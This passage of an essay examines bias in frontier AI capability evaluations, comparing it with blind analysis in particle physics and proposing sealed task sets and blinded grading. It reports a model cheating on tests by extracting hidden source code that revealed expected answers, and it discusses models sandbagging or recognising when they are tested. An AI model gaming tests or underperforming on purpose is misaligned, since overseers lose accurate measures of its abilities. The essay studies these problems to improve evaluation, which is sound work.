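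METR therefore checks both failed and successful runs. Finding a fault behind a failure tends to raise the score, and finding a trick behind a success lowers it. The corrections should be fair if evaluators check both kinds of run equally hard. But evaluators who know the total may spend longer looking for broken tools when it looks surprisingly low, and for cheating when it looks surprisingly high. Each correction would be justified, but the final score would still lean toward what they expected.

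The CERN group produced its split A2 peak by finding real faults mainly in the runs that didn't show the split, and rejecting those runs. Nothing in METR's description suggests that METR does anything similar. But researchers could always find an excuse to reject a run on a complicated detector, and they probably can for an AI run that lasts several hours and includes many tool calls.

### How to score cheating

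A model that cheats on a task has neither clearly failed nor clearly succeeded. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

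The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

- **Counting them as failures**, METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **Discarding them** gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **Counting them as successes** gave more than 270 hours.

METR's standard method is reasonable because a model that cheated did not do the work. But the model might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been harder, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the runs avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. An evaluator with a preferred answer could defend any of these numbers. The choice resembles deciding whether to keep an awkward event in the signal region.

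METR published all three and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It then judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. For that reason, it did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR handled this honestly, and its conclusion may well be right. But its own test contributed little to that conclusion, and a judgement based on the trend can easily miss a model that departs from it.

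Even one team can handle cheating in different ways, as Anthropic did within one document. After publishing the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic improved its cheating detection and corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. For the single-agent score, it marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked sources and reran eleven flagged problems, of which the model still solved eight. Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points. If Anthropic had marked all eleven answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. The difference was harmless here because BrowseComp does not decide any safety threshold.

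### Which curve to fit

METR fits a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and defines the model's time horizon as the task length where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in this calculation, a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the available tasks, so their curves cross 50 percent near the edge of the data, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

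The same report tested other defensible choices, and several moved the results further:

- Other reasonable curves lowered recent time horizons by up to 35 percent.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
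- Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR considers this very uncertain. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

Better performance on easy tasks can also lower a model's time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the result fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on those tasks had been flattening the curve.

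Most of these alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR also thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. But many people will remember only the central figure. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it on the full set of tasks but not on the private ones.

Choosing among curves after seeing the results is the closest match to tuning cuts in particle physics. METR's mistake raises a separate worry, because time horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate and nobody has a reason to look for an error that leaves new results close to that trend. METR did find this one and published a correction that lowered its headline figures.

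### From mixed results to a verdict

Evaluators usually end up with many test results that point in different directions, and the tests themselves can stop being useful. This happened when Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the company's threshold for automated AI research at the time. A model at that level could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic had built automated tests on which a low score would rule this out. Opus 4.6 passed the mark on most tasks in one set and scored 0.61 on another, where the mark was 0.60. Anthropic decided that the tests no longer gave useful evidence for a rule-out.

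Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic noticed that several of the five who had answered "likely" or "already" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks, and it contacted all five. According to Anthropic, each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reports that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

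This is a simple case of stopping bias, because the five surprising answers got a second look and the eleven expected ones did not. If some of those eleven respondents had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance what survey result would rule out AI R&D-4. It expected only that a model at that level would receive "many affirmative responses", and five out of sixteen could count as many or few.

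METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic later used the survey to argue that the risk was very low. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. It said a more accurate summary would be that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent, so even sixteen such answers would be compatible with any chance below 50 percent. METR also thought the form might steer people toward low answers, because it described some abilities as ones "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

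METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The conclusion was probably correct, but the survey could not have established it.

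Anthropic also had less to gain than it might seem from ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4. A model at that threshold requires a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the developer has reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was uncertain about the verdict, so it wrote a report to meet the second requirement anyway.

The threshold for a warning can also change. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, experts use the model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and graders count the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures suggest a more capable model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. Groups using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures and those using Opus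 4.6 averaged 6.6, so neither model would have triggered the old warning. Opus 4.5 was fairly close to the old threshold, but both models are far from the new one.

Anthropic has since reworded a more important threshold, the one for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi calls the new wording a reasonable main concern but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. The commentator also expects any leading developer to change a threshold that its model has technically crossed in a way that seems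 harmless. Sometimes that would be the right decision, since a developer can learn that a threshold was badly written, but people who know the result are poor judges of whether they would have rewritten the threshold without it.

### Two transcripts out of fifty

A small change can be enough to alter an evaluation's verdict. Suppose evaluators give a model one attempt at each of 50 cyber tasks and will declare a rule-out if the exact one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is below 20 percent.

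The model clearly succeeds at four tasks and clearly fails at 44. The results of the other two are open to dispute. In one, the model crashed the target program and was one step from taking control of it. In the other, its exploit worked, but it had used a hint that the evaluators had accidentally left in a file. The evaluators could score each run as a success or a failure, or discard it as faulty.

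| Decision on the two transcripts | Successes | Upper bound | Rule-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 4 of 50 | 17.4% | Yes |
| One fails, one discarded | 4 of 49 | 17.7% | Yes |
| Both discarded | 4 of 48 | 18.1% | Yes |
| One succeeds, one fails | 5 of 50 | 19.9% | Yes |
| One succeeds, one discarded | 5 of 49 | 20.3% | No |
| Both succeed | 6 of 50 | 22.3% | No |

All six decisions are defensible, but two of them prevent a rule-out, and an evaluator who knows the count knows which two. Someone who wants a rule-out needs only one good reason to call one of the transcripts a failure, and the transcripts contain several.

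The earlier choices can have larger effects. Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 20 percent, so it should not pass. A single set of 50 attempts would still produce a rule-out 4.8 percent of the time. If the evaluators find some fault with each set that doesn't produce a rule-out and run it again, up to five sets in all, the chance of a rule-out rises to about 22 percent.

Cautious choices can change the verdict just as much. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would get a rule-out about 62 percent of the time. If evaluators test five equally able snapshots and use the highest score, as Anthropic's approach would suggest, all five must qualify for a rule-out, and the chance falls to about 9 percent. This rule is harsh, but its effect is predictable because evaluators can adopt it before they see any scores.

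### Who gains from which answer

Developers can have reasons to want either low or high scores. Ruling out a dangerous capability spares them the obligations that come with crossing a threshold. But they also sell models on their abilities, which gives them reason to find the prompt that shows a model at its best. Announcing a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra, may also make a company look responsible, while missing one may bring blame for the harm that follows.

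Deadlines also make it tempting to accept the first plausible answer, whatever it is. Anthropic says its staff used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyze the results "under time pressure".

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the developer's cooperation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its risk report but did not use it. Even if nobody asks an evaluator to be lenient, it has a reason to be if it wants access to the next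 model.

Evaluators can also gain from alarming results, since an organization that exists to warn people about dangerous AI gets more attention, and perhaps more funding, when it finds some. An evaluator known for reporting a particular trend has some stake in the next model fitting it. METR says that once a model is public, it publishes an estimate as soon as it has one that it "can stand behind". This is sensible, but METR may take longer to stand behind a surprising number than an expected one.

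These pressures push scores in different directions, and nobody knows how strongly, so readers can't correct for them by adjusting a published score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 11.3-hour figure would suit a developer seeking a rule-out, while the 270-hour figure would suit a developer advertising its model or an evaluator raising an alarm. METR published both figures and explained why it trusted neither.

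## Can elicitation be finished without seeing the score that counts?

Evaluators could finish most of the elicitation without seeing that score. They would divide their tasks into a development set and a sealed set, much as E791's physicists divided their data into a sideband and a hidden box. On the development tasks, they could see every outcome and try any prompt or tool. They would run the sealed tasks, which decide the verdict, only after freezing the setup. Published protocols for AI evaluation already contain most of these steps, but they don't hide the score while the evaluators are still making choices.

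### What published protocols ask for

The most explicit stopping rule comes from METR (2024), in a set of example guidelines for elicitation. Evaluators improve a model's setup on one group of tasks, test it on another, and sort the failures they find into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix and tell evaluators nothing about ability. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds.
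- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of its token budget, the amount of text it may produce.

Evaluators must fix every spurious failure on the development tasks. They must then either deal with all the other major kinds of failure, or deal with the five most important causes and find that new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then stop and run the test tasks. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. In its guide to the wider protocol, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month.

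More recent advice is stricter about keeping the two sets apart. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It calls tuning a setup on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80 percent for tuning and 20–30 percent for the final evaluation. It also advises evaluators not to look at the final set while they tune, and to record every change they try. The document does not cover tests of AI agents, including most realistic cyber tests, though the network thinks many of the practices apply to them.

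The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a checklist for its staff, summarized in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against data leakage, exhaust the promising prompting techniques and report what failed as well as what worked. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". NIST, the US federal standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance.

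There appears to be no published proposal to hide a threshold score from evaluators until they have finished elicitation. METR's evaluators read the transcripts of the final test and decide which failures to repair, and nothing stops them from knowing the total score. Google DeepMind's *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (2026) announces a "double-blind" evaluation, but the blinding is meant to keep the test questions from the developer so that nobody can train the model on them. The scheme below is extrapolated from physics, and nobody seems to have tried it on a capability threshold.

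### A hidden box made of tasks

Suppose evaluators have 100 cyber tasks and want to know whether a model's success rate is below 20 percent. They could proceed as follows:

1. Someone outside the elicitation team sorts the tasks by subject and difficulty, then splits each group at random into 50 development tasks and 50 sealed tasks.
2. The elicitors work on the development tasks with every score and transcript open to them.
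3. They stop when they have met a stopping rule that they wrote down at the start.
4. They freeze the model snapshot, prompts, tools, token budget, number of runs per task, scoring rule and list of faults that make a run invalid.
5. They run the frozen setup on the sealed tasks. A program checks for invalid runs without showing anyone the successes.
6. The evaluators reveal the score.

E791's physicists had to record their events and then avoid looking at some of them. Evaluators can leave the sealed tasks unrun until the freeze, so there are no results to see early. Elicitors should know what kinds of task to expect but not what the sealed tasks contain, because an elicitor who has read them may build a tool tailored to them. For the same reason, the people who wrote those tasks should not do the elicitation, though a small organization may not have enough staff to separate the two roles.

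Evaluators may also be able to hand the elicitation to an AI model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had one model build a scaffold for another. The builder tested its ideas on sample cases before a final run on a hidden benchmark, with instructions to avoid overfitting to the samples. A person who sees the final score cannot forget it, but if it leaks to an AI builder, evaluators can start again with a fresh copy that has never seen it.

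### Cheap runs and scarce tasks

An evaluator can rerun a task many times for the cost of some computing, whereas E791 could not cheaply rerun its kaon beam. Good tasks are much harder to get than reruns, because each one must be written by someone who understands the threat, and it loses much of its value once a solution becomes public.

More runs cannot fully make up for a shortage of tasks. If a model always solves or always fails a given task, 500 runs spread over 50 tasks give no more information about the wider class of tasks than one run of each task would. Repeated runs of one task usually give correlated but not identical results. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs give about as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 91, independent runs.

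Repeated runs are more useful on the development tasks, where elicitors only need to know whether a change helps on those same tasks. If a model succeeds on about 10 percent of runs, one attempt at each of 50 tasks gives a success rate with a standard error of roughly 4 points, which would hide most improvements. With ten attempts at each task, the measured difference between two prompts would have a standard error of about 2 points.

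Once evaluators have seen which sealed tasks a model failed and why, they also can't seal those tasks again for the next model, because what they learned will influence how they set it up. Physicists who doubt a result can sometimes collect more data, as the Crystal Ball group did with the zeta, but evaluators would have to write new tasks.

### When to stop

Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer, so blinding has to prevent something different here than it does in physics. Elicitors who tune a setup on the threshold tasks themselves will tend to overestimate the model. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 10 percent. If the runs are independent, the best prompt will on average score about 9 out of 50, or 18 percent. Physicists make the same mistake when they tune cuts to a fluctuation, but here it makes a rule-out less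 likely.

One objection to this scheme is that if overfitting errs on the side of caution, evaluators could tune openly on all 100 tasks and accept the inflated score. If a model stays below the threshold even then, the rule-out is stronger than one from a frozen setup. That is true if the elicitors keep trying, but people who can see the deciding score can stop once it is comfortably low. Inflated scores also cause false alarms, and a developer that has had several may stop taking its own threshold seriously.

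The stopping rule therefore matters more than the split. A pass rate alone does not tell evaluators what more effort would achieve, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a UK AISI post, points out. One possible rule has three conditions, with illustrative numbers:

- The elicitors have met METR's conditions for dealing with failures.
- The last five serious changes together raised the development score by less than 5 points, with ten runs per task.
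- The elicitors have spent at least as much effort as the relevant attacker could.

The reasoning for the third condition comes from a Frontier Model Forum report, which defines sufficient elicitation by what realistic adversaries would achieve with the resources and techniques available to them. An evaluator worried about a lone amateur can therefore stop much earlier than one worried about a government. Without a minimum level of effort, a team could meet the second condition by trying five weak ideas.

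None of the conditions includes the threshold. If elicitors could stop "when the model is clearly below 20 percent", they would put less work into models that looked safe than into models that looked dangerous.

Elicitors will still get a strong hint of the sealed score from the development score, so the split, like prescaling in physics, leaves room for stopping bias. An elicitor who sees 4 successes on 50 development tasks can expect between 1 and 9 on the sealed ones about nine times in ten. A rule-out requires at most 5 sealed successes, so the odds are roughly two to one in favor of a rule-out.

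Evaluators could weaken the hint by giving the sealed set a secret mix of difficulties, with either more or fewer hard tasks than the development set. The difference would work like KTeV's secret constant, because elicitors could see whether a change helped without knowing how the result would compare with the threshold. But the scheme's designers would have to keep the same kinds of task in both sets and choose the sealed mix to represent the threat. Choosing it to confuse the elicitors would spoil the measurement.

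### Why not disguise the score instead?

If elicitors worked on all the tasks and saw only a disguised score, the disguise could not be a hidden sign flip. KTeV had to drop its sign flip early, and elicitors would have to drop theirs on the first day, because they try a change to find out whether it raises the score.

If a hidden offset were added to the score, elicitors could still see whether each change raised or lowered it, but they could also work out the true score by reading the transcripts. Even if they saw only the total, they would be tuning on the tasks that decide the verdict, so the chosen setup would benefit from lucky fluctuations.

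SNO hid its count by removing some events and adding others. Removing tasks at random would not hide the result of a capability evaluation, because that result is a success rate rather than a total. A model that succeeds on 8 percent of 50 tasks will succeed on about 8 percent of any 35 chosen at random. To hide the rate, a program would have to withhold successes and failures in different secret proportions, which is hard to do convincingly with only four successes.

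Adding fake successes works better, at least in theory. Suppose the model really succeeds on 4 sealed tasks, and an outsider adds a secret number of fake successes between 0 and 12, each equally likely. The evaluators see a total between 4 and 16. If they see 11, the real number could be anywhere from 0 to 11, so they can't tell from the total whether the result is a rule-out. But about 15 percent of the time, the outsider would add one fake success or none, and the evaluators would know the result was a rule-out because a total of 5 or less guarantees it.

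The fakes would also have to be believable. An outsider could make them by giving the model the solution to a task and editing the hint out of the transcript, but the model might then go straight to an answer it would normally have to search for. Real successes on easier tasks would look more natural, though an experienced evaluator might notice that the tasks were easy.

This makes salting a poor way to hide the score during elicitation, when holding back the tasks is simpler and safer. Salting could still be useful between the sealed runs and the reveal, when somebody may need to read transcripts to check whether the test worked.

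### What the split costs

Each task that evaluators use for development leaves one fewer for the final evaluation. If a model succeeds on 8 of 100 sealed tasks, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 14.0 percent. If it succeeds on 4 of 50, the same observed rate, the upper bound rises to about 17.4 percent.

| Sealed tasks | Upper bound if 8% succeed | Most successes allowed for a rule-out below 20% | Chance of a rule-out if the true rate is 10% |
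|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0% | 13 | 88% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 5 | 62% |
| 25 | 23.1% | 1 | 27% |

The last row shows a set of 100 tasks split by the rule of thumb from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which keeps about a quarter for the final evaluation. With that split, the evaluation would usually fail to rule out the prohibited success rate for a model whose true rate is half as high. The network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with many tasks can use a smaller share for tuning. For threshold tests, it would often make sense to reverse the proportions and keep most of the tasks sealed.

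Losing precision, unlike weak elicitation, errs on the side of caution. It makes evaluators less able to clear a safe model but no more likely to clear a dangerous one, since the bound already allows for the smaller number of tasks. The developer faces delay or unnecessary safeguards, so it will be tempted to shrink the development set, which weakens elicitation again.

Two teams could recover the lost precision by swapping sets. Team A would develop on the first 50 tasks and run its frozen setup on the other 50, and Team B would do the reverse. Together they would produce 100 sealed outcomes, and 8 successes would again give a bound near 14 percent. That bound would describe the average of the two setups, so if one team did much better, evaluators would have to use that team's result and its looser bound. Swapping also doubles the labor and works only if the teams don't talk to each other.

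Evaluators could also develop on older or public tasks and save all the new ones for the sealed set, but the older or public tasks are often easier. A scaffold that works well on a one-hour task may lose track of its plan on a ten-hour one. The elicitors would see the development score level off and stop according to their rule, without seeing the failures that occur on longer tasks. Splitting tasks randomly within each difficulty group avoids most of this problem if there are enough hard tasks. With only six very hard tasks, the elicitors would have three to develop on and would learn little about how the model fails on such tasks.

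METR treats a development score far above the final score as a possible sign of overfitting, and suggests trying a less tuned setup to see whether the tuning hurt. If the less tuned setup does better on the sealed tasks, the elicitors overfitted. If both do badly, the development tasks were probably too easy or too different to prepare the model for the sealed ones.

### What can stay visible during the sealed runs

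Somebody has to know whether the sealed runs are working. If the network fails overnight, evaluators need to find out before they reveal a score of zero. But several of the signals that they would naturally watch can leak the answer:

- **Crashes.** Evaluators can usually see that a run crashed without learning much. The time of the crash can say more, since a run that lasted nine hours had probably got further than one that ended after ten minutes.
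- **Refusals.** A run in which the model refuses is almost always a failure, so 40 refusals in 50 runs would leave at most 10 successes. Evaluators should find and fix refusals on the development tasks, then have a program raise an alarm only if the sealed rate exceeds a limit that they set beforehand.
- **Tool errors.** A cyber attack can look like a broken tool. If the target program stops responding, the cause might be a faulty server or a model that has found a serious flaw. The program should report faults in the evaluators' own equipment but say nothing about the state of the target.
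- **Time and cost.** A model may stop when it has solved a task and use its whole budget when it hasn't. An evaluator who sees the computing bill could estimate the number of successes from it.

An evaluation program could report only whether each batch of runs is valid and, if not, which known fault it found. This would flag problems without revealing the result, as the program that checked MiniBooNE's hidden data did. The evaluation program could also run every task for the same length of time, whatever the model does, though this wastes computing.

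A program can only check for faults that somebody thought of. Agent tests depend on so much software that bugs are common, and some bugs make a task impossible without causing an error. For example, the program may count a missing file as an ordinary failure. Before the freeze, evaluators could check that each sealed task can be solved, either by having someone outside the team solve it or by running a reference solution through the same system.

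### Repairing a broken run

Some faults will come to light only after the reveal. If a problem causes a spurious failure in the final test, METR's guidelines let evaluators fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stay as they are. The guidelines are much stricter about successes. Evaluators who think a success was spurious should change the task and rerun it only if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification, or if people who retry it find it significantly easier than before.

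The two kinds of repair are treated differently because a developer that wants a rule-out gains nothing by turning failures into successes but much by finding reasons to discard successes. With 6 successes in 50, it needs to reclassify only one as a failure to get below 20 percent. METR therefore says that researchers should not use their discretion over excluding or redoing runs to reduce the total, and treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

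Repairs that raise the score can also mislead. Suppose the reveal shows 4 successes, and evaluators then find faults in 20 of the failed runs and rerun them. If the faults had not affected the model, and its true success rate is 10 percent, the reruns will add about two successes by chance. The total of 6 would no longer give a rule-out. This errs on the side of caution, but an organization that wants an alarming result could use such reruns to produce one.

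A workable rule could treat the time of the repair and its direction separately:

- **Before the reveal**, the program checks every sealed run against the frozen list of faults and reruns the broken ones with the same setup. Nobody knows which repairs will help, so they need no further limits. If a run succeeded in spite of a fault, the success stands unless the fault gave away the answer.
- **After the reveal**, evaluators may rerun a failure once if a newly discovered fault prevented a fair attempt. They must check all the failures for the same fault, publish the score with and without the repairs, and use the higher one for the verdict.
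- **After the reveal**, evaluators may withdraw a success only on METR's conditions, and must again publish both scores. A withdrawal can't turn a model that failed to get a rule-out into one that has it. For that, evaluators would need fresh sealed tasks.

The last provision is stricter than anything physicists impose on themselves. Readers of a dark matter paper do little harm if they misjudge a late cut like LUX's, but a verdict on whether a model crosses a threshold may decide whether the developer releases it that week. The drawback is that the rule will sometimes delay a safe model because a task was badly built and writing new ones takes time.

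Evaluators may also read the sealed transcripts and realize that a better prompt would have worked. They should not ignore that prompt just because they had frozen the setup, and Klein and Roodman give physicists the same freedom. If the better prompt raises the score above the threshold, the rule-out fails. If the score stays below it, the rule-out is more convincing, because the model had extra help from elicitors who had already seen the tasks.

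### What blinding leaves untouched

Blinding does not help a team think of better ways to elicit a model's abilities. A careful but unimaginative team can follow its stopping rule, freeze an inferior setup and get a low score without any bias. UK AISI cites research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. Techniques also improve after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin for future improvements or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

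Blinding also cannot deal with a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, and that some may use this to appear less dangerous. A fixed stopping rule could make the problem worse, because if the model holds back consistently on the development tasks, its score will level off early and the elicitors will conclude that they have reached its limit.

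As an optional check, METR suggests training a model to perform below its ability unless given a password, then putting it through the whole procedure without the password. If the elicitors recover its full score, their methods can overcome at least this kind of concealment. A model that hides its abilities without being deliberately trained to might be harder to catch, since nobody would have a password that reveals what it can do.

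## Can scoring be settled without knowing which way the result falls?

After evaluators freeze the elicitation, somebody still has to decide whether each sealed transcript counts as a success or a failure. That means judging events one by one, a kind of analysis that Klein and Roodman doubt anyone can do blind.

Klein and Roodman don't explain why this is difficult, but in a search for a rare decay, a discovery can rest on a single event. A physicist who inspects an event in the signal region therefore knows how accepting it would affect the result. A hidden box could keep the physicist from knowing this only if it also prevented the inspection.

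Evaluators can reduce bias in grading AI transcripts by letting the grader read the whole attempt while hiding which model made it and how its score will affect the total. To favor a result, a grader has to know which score would support it, but the grader doesn't need to know that to judge what the model did.

### What a grader need not know

The model's identity is the most important thing to hide from graders. A grader who wants a rule-out and recognizes the new model can mark down every doubtful success without knowing anything else. Deleting the model's name is not enough, because version numbers, dates, the scaffold's name or an unusually large token budget could also identify it.

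A grader who knows the running total knows how much the next decision matters. If a rule-out allows 5 successes in 50, a grader who has already counted 5 has a reason to look for a flaw in the sixth apparent success. Someone who reads all 50 transcripts will keep count without being told to, so evaluators would have to divide the transcripts among several people or mix in others that don't belong to the total. With an AI grader, they can open a new session for each transcript so that it has no memory of the earlier ones.

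The threshold is harder to hide because developers publish theirs. Evaluators could still withhold the number of successes it allows, but this adds little if the graders don't know which transcripts count toward that number.

Evaluators can also accidentally reveal which transcripts will decide the verdict. If a manager sends back two doubtful transcripts for a second opinion, the graders will guess that the result depends on them. Two graders should therefore read every transcript, and a third should settle all their disagreements. In its staff survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead followed up only the five surprising answers.

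### Grading a shuffled pile

No AI developer or evaluator seems to have published such a procedure for a capability threshold, so the one below is a proposal. It uses the earlier example of 50 sealed tasks and a threshold of a 20 percent success rate.

1. The rule writers grade older models' transcripts separately and turn each disagreement into a clause of the scoring rule. The rule has to cover partial successes, accidental hints and cheating. It must also settle whether a cheating run counts as a failure, a success or nothing, since that choice alone moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270.
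2. They freeze the rule.
3. Someone outside the grading team removes identifying details and shuffles the new model's 50 transcripts with 50 from older models and 60 planted ones. The outsider knows the correct scores of the planted transcripts, which are 35 successes and 25 failures.
4. Graders who took no part in the elicitation score the whole pile, give a reason for each score and hand in their scores as final.
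5. The outsider reveals the planted transcripts first. If the graders made more errors than a limit set in advance, other graders redo the pile while the new model's score is still hidden.
6. The outsider reveals the rest.

The older transcripts should include attempts at the same tasks. Otherwise, a grader will be able to tell from the task which model was working on it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of freezing a scoring rule, though not of shuffling. The study tested whether AI models could work out the laws of invented or outdated physical worlds, such as one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts for each world into one file. The file's header contained a hash, a short code that changes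 if anyone alters a single character, and a program checked the file against the hash at every update. If a criterion proved flawed, Zhang would issue a new version, flag the change in the results, and keep the old version for experiments already run under it.

Some of the criteria settle doubtful cases that a looser rule would leave to the grader. In one world, models had to describe what they observed without using words such as "inertia" or "friction". Under Zhang's rule, a model broke the ban even if it mentioned a concept only to deny that it applied. Without that clause, a grader who knew the score could have argued for either verdict.

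Two AI judges, one from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT family, scored every output independently. If they disagreed on more than 25 percent of the outputs for any world, a person would review every disagreement. This procedure leaves two gaps. Claude and GPT models were among those being tested, so each judge sometimes scored outputs from its own family. And if both judges made the same mistake, no person would review it.

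### Measuring the graders' errors

Planted transcripts can expose a mistake that two graders share, because the correct score doesn't come from either of them. The outsider needs a way to establish that score. They can run an exploit to see whether it works. To check for cheating, they can leave a file containing a hint in a copy of the task and record whether the model opened it.

The closest published method seems to come from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of language models as judges. The study compares the score a model gives its own answers with a "gold" judgment of the same answers. Without the gold judgment, a model's high marks for its own work could reflect either bias or good work.

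Suppose the graders mark 4 of the new model's 50 attempts as successes. The upper bound on the success rate is 17.4 percent, which would be a rule-out if the graders never missed a success. But if they miss a fraction m of real successes, the true bound is higher:

bound on true success rate = 17.4% / (1 − m)

The planted successes give an upper limit on m. If the graders recognize all 35, they can say with 95 percent confidence that m is below 8.2 percent, and the bound rises to 18.9 percent. One miss puts the limit on m at 12.9 percent and the bound at 19.9 percent, so the rule-out barely survives. Two misses push the bound to 20.9 percent, and the rule-out fails. (Each of the two limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so together they guarantee only 90 percent confidence. Evaluators who want 95 percent overall would need tighter limits.)

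The planted failures catch the opposite mistake. If the graders wrongly pass 1 of the 25, they would wrongly pass about 2 in every 50 real failures, which might account for half of the 4 successes. Subtracting those 2 would lower the score because of a single grading error, so it would be safer to leave the count alone and accept a possible false alarm.

Planted cases are only useful if they are as hard to grade as the real ones. Graders will rarely misjudge an exploit that plainly works, so a set of easy cases would make them look more accurate than they are. Several of the planted successes should be hard to recognize, such as a run in which the model gained control of the program but reported that it had failed.

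The graders would then have to read 160 transcripts instead of 50, with two readers for each. Agent transcripts can cover hours of work, so a small team might have to plant fewer transcripts and accept a weaker limit on its errors.

### Does knowing the source change the score?

Nearly all the recent experiments on this question use language models as graders. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score answers written by three of them (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT OSS 120B and Sarvam M), but no model scored its own answers. The test had 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Each judge scored the same stored answers twice, once without the name of the model that wrote them and once with it, in a fresh session each time.

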